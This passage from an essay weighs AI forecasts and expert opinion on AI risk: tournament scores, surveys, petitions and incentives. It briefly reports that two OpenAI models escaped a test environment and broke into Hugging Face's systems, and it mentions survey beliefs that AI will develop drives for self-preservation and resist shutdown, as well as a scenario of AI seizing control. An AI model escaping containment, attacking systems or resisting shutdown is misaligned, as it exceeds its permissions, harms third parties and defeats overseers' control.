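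Yudkowsky's argument also limits what people who worry about AGI can claim. If outsiders can rarely forecast a breakthrough more than a year or two ahead, then confidence that AGI will arrive in five years is as hard to justify as confidence that it won't. He acknowledged this and gave no date. He concluded that people who wait for an agreed signal will start preparing too late.

Oren Etzioni thinks that signals, which he calls canaries, will appear before AGI arrives. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that his position requires ample time between these signals and AGI. Waiting for a warning would be justified if it came ten years ahead, but not if it came six months ahead. Anyone who proposes to wait for a sign should therefore name it and estimate how much time it would leave.

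## Score recent forecasts from both sides

The records of today's forecasters are easy to misuse because each side can accurately quote its own best forecast and its opponents' worst.

A fair scorer sets the rules and decides which forecasts count before looking at the results, then counts all of them, including the dull ones. Being wrong by ten years is the same size of error whether the event came early or late, and if one side gets half a mark for a near miss, so does the other. When an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 30% chance should be penalized less than someone who called it certain, so forecasts with probabilities are worth more than bare assertions. The scorer should also compare everyone with a simple rule, such as assuming that the current trend will continue, because forecasters who can't beat it haven't shown any special insight.

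The closest thing to such a comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release.

### The tournament of 2022

The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and in the fourth each team saw other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and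 they wrote more than five million words explaining them.

Paying people for accuracy about extinction is hard because nobody could collect the prize if it happened, and few people care about a prize due in 2100. The organisers set money aside to reward accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and also rewarded persuasive arguments. On the extinction questions, participants gave their own estimates without payment, then earned money for predicting the superforecasters' and experts' answers. The researchers tested this method separately on 1,500 members of the public. People paid for predicting superforecasters' answers forecast short-run events about as well as those paid for accuracy, and better than those paid nothing. Nobody can yet test whether the method works for events decades away.

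| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years because of AI | 12% | 2% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Human extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | Almost the same |

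For AI and nuclear war, the figures in the expert column come from specialists in each risk. "Extinction" meant a world population below 5,000 (Astral Codex Ten, *The Extinction Tournament*).

The agreement about asteroids suggests the experts did not simply inflate every small probability. Both groups had a long record of impacts. Where there was no such record, their estimates differed by as much as a factor of eight. The forecasters' general outlook also mattered, because people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons too.

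The two groups disagreed much less about whether powerful AI was coming. Experts expected a system that met the question's long list of abilities by 2046, and superforecasters expected one by 2060. When the organisers later asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what such a system would do.

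Four months of argument barely narrowed the disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since no result would prove them wrong about the distant future. The paper notes that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. This is suggestive, but someone can consistently expect AI to be unremarkable in 2024 and deadly in 2060.

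Participants had more ordinary explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions, and he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He found that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which means many of the people who might have persuaded others or been persuaded had left. But shallow discussion probably isn't the whole explanation, because a smaller group of sceptics and concerned forecasters talked for much longer in 2023 and also converged very little.

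### The first 38 results

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI. The institute compared their probabilities with the results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions.

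| AI result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on clean energy, so their AI results don't show that they are better forecasters in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was about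 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did.

The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The difference between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Individuals in both groups did no better than they would have by assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. These simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even that was not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

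The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run views to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero.

### Scoring the olympiad question

The usual penalty for a probability forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident mistake scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the penalties were:

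- superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95
- experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84

Both groups did far worse than a coin toss, and on this measure the experts look only slightly better. The likelihood ratio gives a clearer comparison. The experts thought the event about 3.7 times as probable as the superforecasters did (0.086/0.023). A reader who began with even odds on which group's probabilities to use for questions like this one would now have odds of 3.7 to 1 on the experts, a probability of 79%.

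If AI had failed to win gold, the ratio would have been 0.977/0.914, or 1.07, in the superforecasters' favour. They would need about twenty similar questions on which nothing happened to make up for the one on which AI won gold. A group that gives very low probabilities can therefore score well for years and then lose its advantage on a single question, while one surprise can make a group that expects surprises everywhere look more accurate than it is.

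One development, language models improving faster than people expected, largely explains all four results in the table. Anyone luckier or better informed about that development would have won on every row. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 for the experts, but this overstates the evidence because it treats the results as independent. If one cause settled all four, the evidence would be worth about as much as a single row, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The right odds are somewhere between that and 65 to 1, and nobody can calculate them exactly from four questions.

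Other forecasting contests help because they cover different years and people. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and still did so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. This matches the tournament's result, though the contest covered the same kind of test in the same period.

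Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored a wider set of 69 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and found no overall bias in either direction. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Choosing only one type of question can therefore make forecasters look too cautious or too excited about AI. Prieto acknowledges that some of the measures were only loosely connected to AI, including the power of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

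### The record of the concerned

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a story describing each year up to 2026. He later founded the AI Futures Project and led the writing of *AI 2027*. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing AI 2027* claims that he "got it all right", then lists some exceptions. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so a reader should look for someone else's assessment of the story.

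*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) marks 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 from Kokotajlo's forecast. The yearly marks add up to 19 correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct and 7 wrong. The share marked correct fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of sixteen for 2024. The marking took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Kokotajlo wrote his forecast as a story without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. The evaluation also doesn't mark a sceptic's forecasts for the same years.

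The successes are still impressive. Kokotajlo expected that by 2023 AI companies would earn back their training costs within about a year, and that developers would turn from making models bigger to letting them work for longer before answering. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he says he was wrong about a flood of AI propaganda and thinks he overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories. He expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking regularly to chatbots in 2026, and puts the true number in the billions.

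Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report is easier to check because it is a calculation. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, using reference points such as the human brain and all of animal evolution. She then estimated how fast "effective" computing power would grow, which is the computation developers can afford multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. She forecast AGI in the 2050s, when effective computing power would reach the amount required.

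Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs to Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast with later measurements. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing, but she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she forecast that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. If AGI needs a trillion times the effective computing power of 2020, reaching it would take about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. In a later version of the model, correcting the inputs moved the forecast date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

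The mistake came from relying mainly on one study of image recognition, where researchers had already made most of the easy gains. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on this input than on the others. Because of the mistake, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

However, we can't yet score the date itself as a miss, because AGI has not arrived and the comparison is with current opinion, which may also be mistaken. Only the inputs have known answers. On those, one forecaster on the concerned side was much too cautious, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were even more cautious. When analysts put the tournament's forecasts of spending, prices and algorithms into Cotra's model, it gave a date of about 2090.

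*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicted superhuman AI arriving in 2027, though Alexander's announcement was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". By the end of that year, the team behind it had pushed its central estimates back to around 2030 or later, and during 2026 it brought them forward again. Forecasters should revise when evidence arrives, but revisions also make it possible to claim success whatever happens. A scorer can prevent that by marking every dated version. The AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that growth in computing power was mostly on pace. In the discussion of that review, the AI Futures Project conceded that the scenario had overestimated how much AI was speeding up work in early 2025.

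Some researchers who worry that dangerous capabilities are near have made badly wrong forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton, who publicly joined them in 2023, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. In 2021, hospitals still depended on radiologists.

The journalist Dylan Matthews, who now works for an organisation that funds AI safety research, dismissed the AI risk movement in 2015. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he calls that dismissal a clear mistake and says he now trusts the community much more. He cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who forecast in 2024 that AI infrastructure would attract $520 billion of investment in 2026, when the total was heading for $650–700 billion. Matthews is right to revise his opinion, but he chose this community after seeing it succeed.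 He also mentions the Extropians, futurists whose speculative forecasts went badly wrong, and an outsider in 2015 would have had trouble telling the two groups apart.

### The record of the sceptics

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He doubted that larger models would become trustworthy or truly understand anything, and wanted researchers to combine neural networks with older symbol-manipulating methods. His essay gave no date and no test, so its score depends on what he meant by a wall. The claim failed almost immediately if he meant a limit on benchmark scores, since the results on MATH and MMLU surprised even the experts in that year's tournament. Marcus did better if he meant a limit on reliability, because language models continued to produce confident falsehoods for years.

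Others made forecasts similar to Marcus's. Karger reports that the tournament's less worried participants were more confident that the "scaling laws", the regular improvement of models as developers add data and computing power, would soon weaken or run into regulation. So far the laws have mostly held. Superforecasters also expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by 2024, but GPT-4 had already cost $63 million by early 2023, according to a leak.

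Marcus soon made a forecast that could be scored. In May 2022 he proposed a $100,000 bet to Elon Musk on five tasks that he thought AI would not master by the end of 2029. They included cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. The deadline is still three years away, but judging these tasks won't require agreement on what counts as a "wall".

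The roboticist Rodney Brooks has done more than any other prominent sceptic to make his forecasts checkable. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, most of them giving a year by which something would happen or before which it would not. He has scored them publicly every January since and intends to continue until 2050. This is much better practice than that of most people on either side, though he does the scoring himself.

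Brooks predicted that a widely recognised "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In January 2024 he counted large language models as fulfilling the prediction, and noted that the key idea dated from 2017, as he had expected it would. But language models are a form of deep learning, the approach he expected something else to overtake, so a stricter marker could call the prediction a miss.

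Many of his entries also take the form "no earlier than". Such a forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date, so it counts as correct even if the event never happens. A sceptic can collect many correct forecasts this way. These forecasts are informative only when someone else expected the event sooner, as many people did with cars.

### Self-driving cars

In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened on time. Until about 2020, sceptics could cite self-driving cars as proof that an impressive demonstration may be a long way from a working product.

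The promise later came partly true. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 and to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. By spring 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. Musk's forecast was wrong on any reading. Brin's was about three years too early if a service in one suburb is enough, and off by much more if he meant a service for most people.

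Brooks was right to expect delays. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with fixed stops and limited hours before 2021, and that fewer than ten cities would have one before 2025. But he also predicted that no service would let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo offered such a service in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks replies that the cars do not drive themselves in the sense everyone meant in 2018, because people in remote centres monitor them and sometimes help. His objection has some merit as a point about the technology, but his prediction was about the availability of a taxi service that passengers can already use.

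Kokotajlo, on the other side of the dispute, made a similar error. He told Collier that his 2021 story had "no self-driving cars" in it, and offered this as evidence that he had not exaggerated progress in the physical world. By 2026, leaving them out had proved too cautious.

The last few per cent of reliability took years longer than the companies said. Sceptics who had concluded that engineers always promise too much then predicted too late a finish. Both errors matter for dangerous capabilities, though the reliability required differs. A driverless taxi company has to be safe on almost every trip before it can open, while an attacker can profit from a system that fails nine times out of ten.

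### Forecasts of 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, the forecasting project AI Digest asked people to predict the coming year in AI. The research group Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. The respondents were far from typical, since half expected HLMI by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would have an extremely bad outcome.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
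|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
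| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters' benchmark predictions were about right on average, but they underestimated revenue by a factor of almost two. This is the opposite of the usual complaint, that enthusiasts exaggerate AI's usefulness. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but even someone who knew the true figure and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only about $19 billion.

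The survey also scored people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later on the same questions, under the same rules. The two groups did about equally well, and the later group's slight advantage could easily be chance. Three members of the team behind *AI 2027* finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That is a strong result, though each did worst on a question where he had expected too much progress. Luck could also have played a large part, because the ranking covers only one year and a dozen related questions.

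In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, forecast AI models' time horizon. This is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures it mainly on software tasks. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5.

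On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours 6 minutes. With that single release, the record had risen in 18 days by more than four-fifths of the amount the median expert expected over eight months, a forecast equivalent to a doubling about every seven months. The record jumps when new models are released, so the 18-day pace is a poor guide to the rest of the year.

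In the same survey, superforecasters gave a median of 2028 for when a model would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success, two years earlier than the experts. This weakens the common assumption that superforecasters are the sceptical group, which reflects their views in 2022. The panel's experts are different people from those of 2022, so the result doesn't show that the two groups changed places.

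### Capabilities and danger

Almost all the forecasts that can be scored so far concern capabilities, money or machines. A forecaster who was right about the olympiad has shown some skill at predicting what AI can do, but the tournament's near-zero correlations give no reason to think this skill carries over to predicting extinction.

Waiting until 2100 will not help much either. The experts gave humanity a 97% chance of surviving AI until then, and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%. If humanity survives, the likelihood ratio is 1.03, so 74 years of survival would barely favour the superforecasters. If humanity does not survive, the evidence would favour the experts by about 8 to 1, but nobody could score the forecasts.

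Smaller harms are the best available substitute, and on those the concerned have a more mixed record. The parts of Kokotajlo's story that failed most clearly were about propaganda and the splitting of the internet into political camps, and the 2025 evaluation also judged that his technical claims had held up better than his social ones. He has since said that the unpublished continuation ended with AI taking control in 2027. His success up to 2026 is no evidence for that ending, because a reader who expected AI to remain harmless could have accepted most of his forecasts for the published years. In the AI Digest survey, on the other hand, forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. They had doubted that a model could give a beginner meaningful help towards such a weapon.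 But the rating covers only what a model could help someone do, not how often people will try or how often they will succeed.

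## Weigh expertise, incentives and selection

Forecasting records are little help in judging how dangerous AI will be, so people often judge claims by who makes them. How much the speaker should matter depends on whether others can check the claim. If an engineer reports that an unreleased model can break into company networks, outsiders can't test this and have to ask whether the engineer is competent and honest. If a philosopher argues that almost any ambitious goal would give a machine a reason to resist shutdown, readers can examine each step themselves, and the philosopher's salary doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

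Most expert opinions combine arguments that anyone can read with a judgement that is hard to explain. An estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe, for example, usually rests on both. Facts about the speaker help a reader decide how far to trust the judgement, but they are a poor substitute for reading the arguments.

### What 111 experts believed

Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 111 of them (about 10%) replied. Most of those he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded him. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% (about ten people) worked on AI safety.

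Respondents rated nine statements based on objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews, and their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. These are only tendencies. Field linked any two beliefs whose correlation was at least 0.25, so many respondents could have held a mix of views from both clusters.

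Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible because AI might cause a catastrophe without being an AGI. One respondent thought the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". The 77% figure therefore doesn't show that most respondents fear machine takeover. Nine in ten invitations went unanswered, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the profession.

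### Whether ignorance explains the lack of concern

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract puts the share who had heard of it at 21%, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

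Respondents were more worried if they knew the ideas. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

People more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.23, which squares to about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for roughly 5% of the differences in that belief.

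Cause and effect could also run the other way. A researcher who thinks AGI is a century off has little reason to read about controlling it, while someone who is already worried reads the literature and may take a job in the field. Safety researchers know the vocabulary because of their work. They averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics, so even ten safety researchers could account for part of the correlation. People can also know the idea without knowing the vocabulary. Half of all respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, though most of them didn't know the technical term for the argument.

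An experiment can separate these explanations, and Field included a small one. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. If ignorance were the main obstacle, the warnings should have raised concern, but Field found no clear effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per reading, so he could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading also does little to correct ignorance.

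An hour-long session had more effect at the Harvard event described earlier, where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that nine of the 15 attendees who had known little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Before the talk, people who knew more about the subject were not significantly more worried than the others, unlike in Field's findings.

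Soares co-wrote the study, the audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. The result shows that a skilled advocate can shift newcomers' views, but that could happen whether the arguments were good or bad, and an hour with LeCun might have shifted them the other way.

In their much larger survey, Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about the issue were more concerned, and they warned that selection might be the reason. Selection and the thinking itself probably both contribute. It would be unfair to dismiss sceptics in general as uninformed, especially since the most concerned people in Field's survey knew slightly less about machine learning. But it is reasonable to ask whether a particular sceptic has answered the argument in question, and whether a particular worrier understands how current systems work.

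### Inside and outside the companies

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives a closer view of how workplaces shape opinion. It reports the 25 interviews described earlier, for which the team invited 182 people. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had worked at one, and nine were academics. Ten came through recommendations or professional contacts, so the reasons people gave are more useful than the percentages.

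Company researchers mostly saw a clear path from today's systems to automated AI research. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work and a company researcher who expected gradual change. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) counts 12 of the 21 people with a clear view as expecting current trends to be enough.

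The two groups also described different norms about what people can say and still be taken seriously. At the companies, leaders encouraged staff to discuss AI that improves itself. One doctoral student said that raising the subject in universities could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that academics treat criticism as a sign of knowledge. The interviewees attributed some of this caution to the AI field's history of broken promises.

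They offered three explanations for the divide: people who believe in the technology go to work for the companies, people inside have seen the progress themselves, and companies exaggerate to please investors. If believers simply move to companies, insiders' confidence only reflects what they thought when they arrived. If they became confident because of what they saw there, outsiders should take it more seriously. Asking the same researchers for forecasts before and after they changed jobs would help to show which matters more, although any change could come from the influence of new colleagues as well as from new evidence. People who have left are useful to ask because they have seen the work and depend less on the employer, though some still own shares. The four former employees in the study had mixed views of the path ahead.

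Insiders' clearest advantage is access to unreleased models. That advantage may grow, since half of the 20 interviewees who addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only four expected a public release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders could not have judged what the unreleased model could do. But *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

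Working outside the AI companies has other benefits. Academics don't have to sell the product, and many study problems on which AI performs badly. Company researchers work mostly on programming and machine learning, where AI is strongest, so they may expect equally fast progress in other fields. Their early access to new models also puts them only months ahead of outsiders. That helps them predict what next year's models will do, but it helps much less in judging whether anyone could control a superintelligence, since nobody has seen one.

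### What the signatures show

The largest body of insider testimony is *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 petition for tools to pace AI development. The number of signers had grown from 1,171 to 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. They also endorsed the claims that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research" and that there is "a real risk" of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the results. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so it is no longer plausible that only people far from the technology worry about losing control of it.

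It is less clear how widespread the worry is inside the companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a calculation, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that by the day of publication 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, about 4% altogether. The Google figure is especially rough, because some signers worked in other parts of Google. Many of the remaining 96% may not have seen the statement yet, so they had not necessarily rejected it.

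Not all the signers were researchers, either. A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from launch day includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. Of its 1,134 signatures, 267 are anonymous, which suggests that some employees thought signing in public might harm them. But the risk was probably small for most signers. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, so their employees were agreeing with their employers.

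The statement gives no date or probability. Mowshowitz, who supports it, praises the wording because people could sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face". The signatories' comments reflect that freedom. Leo Gao of OpenAI said people must coordinate to slow a "deadly race" if they are to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan.

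People also sign documents they partly disagree with. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. For *Why They're Worried*, a student paper from MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) contacted 143 of the letter's early signers and heard from 37. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes mentioned in the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but signed, as others did, to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. The 2026 statement is shorter and its request is more modest, so its signers probably agree with more of it, but signing it still doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

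### Incentives on both sides

According to The AI Daily Brief, critics accused the signers of virtue signalling, naivety about China, and regulatory capture (seeking rules that protect established companies from competitors). AI companies do have reasons to make their products sound powerful. One interviewee, a start-up founder, said the companies need to "raise another $20 billion every year". A technology that might soon surpass its inventors is easier to sell to investors than a useful office tool.

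Large companies can benefit from regulation because they can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small rival, but warnings about dangerous models can also cost them money. Nolan reports that export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market for several weeks in 2026, and that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a belief among AI developers that no company can risk slowing down alone. A frightened company would therefore ask the government to act, but so would one that only wanted to look responsible without losing ground to competitors, which makes the request poor evidence of real fear.

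People who work full-time on AI risk have incentives too. Soares runs an institute devoted to the danger and has written a book about it, so evidence that AI was safe would threaten his life's work. An AI safety fellowship paid for Field's survey. David Krueger, one of Field's co-authors on the interviews, founded a non-profit that campaigns on AI. But some people may have chosen these careers because they already believed AI was dangerous, in which case their salaries did not create the belief.

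On the sceptical side, academics can lose standing by taking a strange idea seriously, and people who remember the AI winters don't want to be fooled again. Some sceptics are also building alternatives to language models, and will find it easier to raise money if investors think language models are reaching their limits.

Everyone has motives, so each side can dismiss the other's views by pointing to them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records some speakers who attribute complacency to denial and another who attributes fear of extinction to male status anxiety. Neither explanation helps establish whether AI is dangerous.

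Incentives change how much weight a person's word deserves. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that an unreleased model can do a certain job. An independent tester would announce success 90% of the time if the model could do it and 20% of the time if it couldn't. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, so the announcement raises the reader's estimate to 60%. A company spokesman might announce success 90% of the time if the model could do the job and 80% of the time if it couldn't. That ratio is only 1.125, so the estimate rises to 27%.

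The spokesman's motive makes his announcement nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the claim less likely than it was before he spoke. If the company publishes the test so that others can run it, they no longer have to take his word. Even then, his motive is a reason to look for what he left out, such as the ten tests that the model failed. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sensibly marks people who lead or co-founded frontier AI companies as having a conflict of interest, explains that this is not an accusation of dishonesty, and still includes their estimates.

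### When equals disagree

After making all these discounts, a reader may still find well-informed, apparently honest people on both sides. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. David Christensen gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are usually reliable, but one calculates that each owes $43 and the other says $45. Both should become less confident, because they are equally likely to have made the mistake. Christensen and Adam Elga argue that people who disagree with a peer should generally move towards the peer's view, and Elga would give the two opinions equal weight.

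Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference between two experts ignores the quality of their reasoning. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of disaster. One expert reads it correctly and says 20%, while the other makes a mistake and says 80%. Splitting the difference moves both to 50%, although only one of them reasoned badly. Kelly thinks that a peer's disagreement is evidence, but that people must weigh it along with the original evidence, which may still favour one side.

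Elga accepts that his rule rarely applies neatly to disputes such as abortion, where opponents disagree about so many connected questions that they don't regard each other as peers. The clusters in Field's survey suggest that AI is a similar case. Someone who thinks AI is a tool will think an opponent is wrong about its goals, its off switch and much else, and is therefore a poor judge of the subject. That reasoning would let people ignore everyone who disagreed with them. Christensen's answer is to judge an opponent's reliability by something outside the dispute, such as training or a record of forecasts.

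An outsider who can't tell which expert is mistaken should start with a view somewhere between theirs. Kelly's point matters once the outsider has studied the arguments. If they find a clear error in one expert's case, they should move towards the other's view, even if the two experts are equally eminent.

### How much a hundred opinions are worth

Experts who studied under the same teachers, read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. Counting each of them separately therefore exaggerates the evidence, even if each expert deserves equal weight.

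Suppose n experts each estimate some quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. If the errors were independent, the variance of the average (a measure of how far it tends to stray) would be one expert's variance divided by n. Shared errors don't cancel out, and they make the variance of the average larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The group is therefore worth only this many independent experts:

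n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, the result is 100/30.7, or about 3.3.

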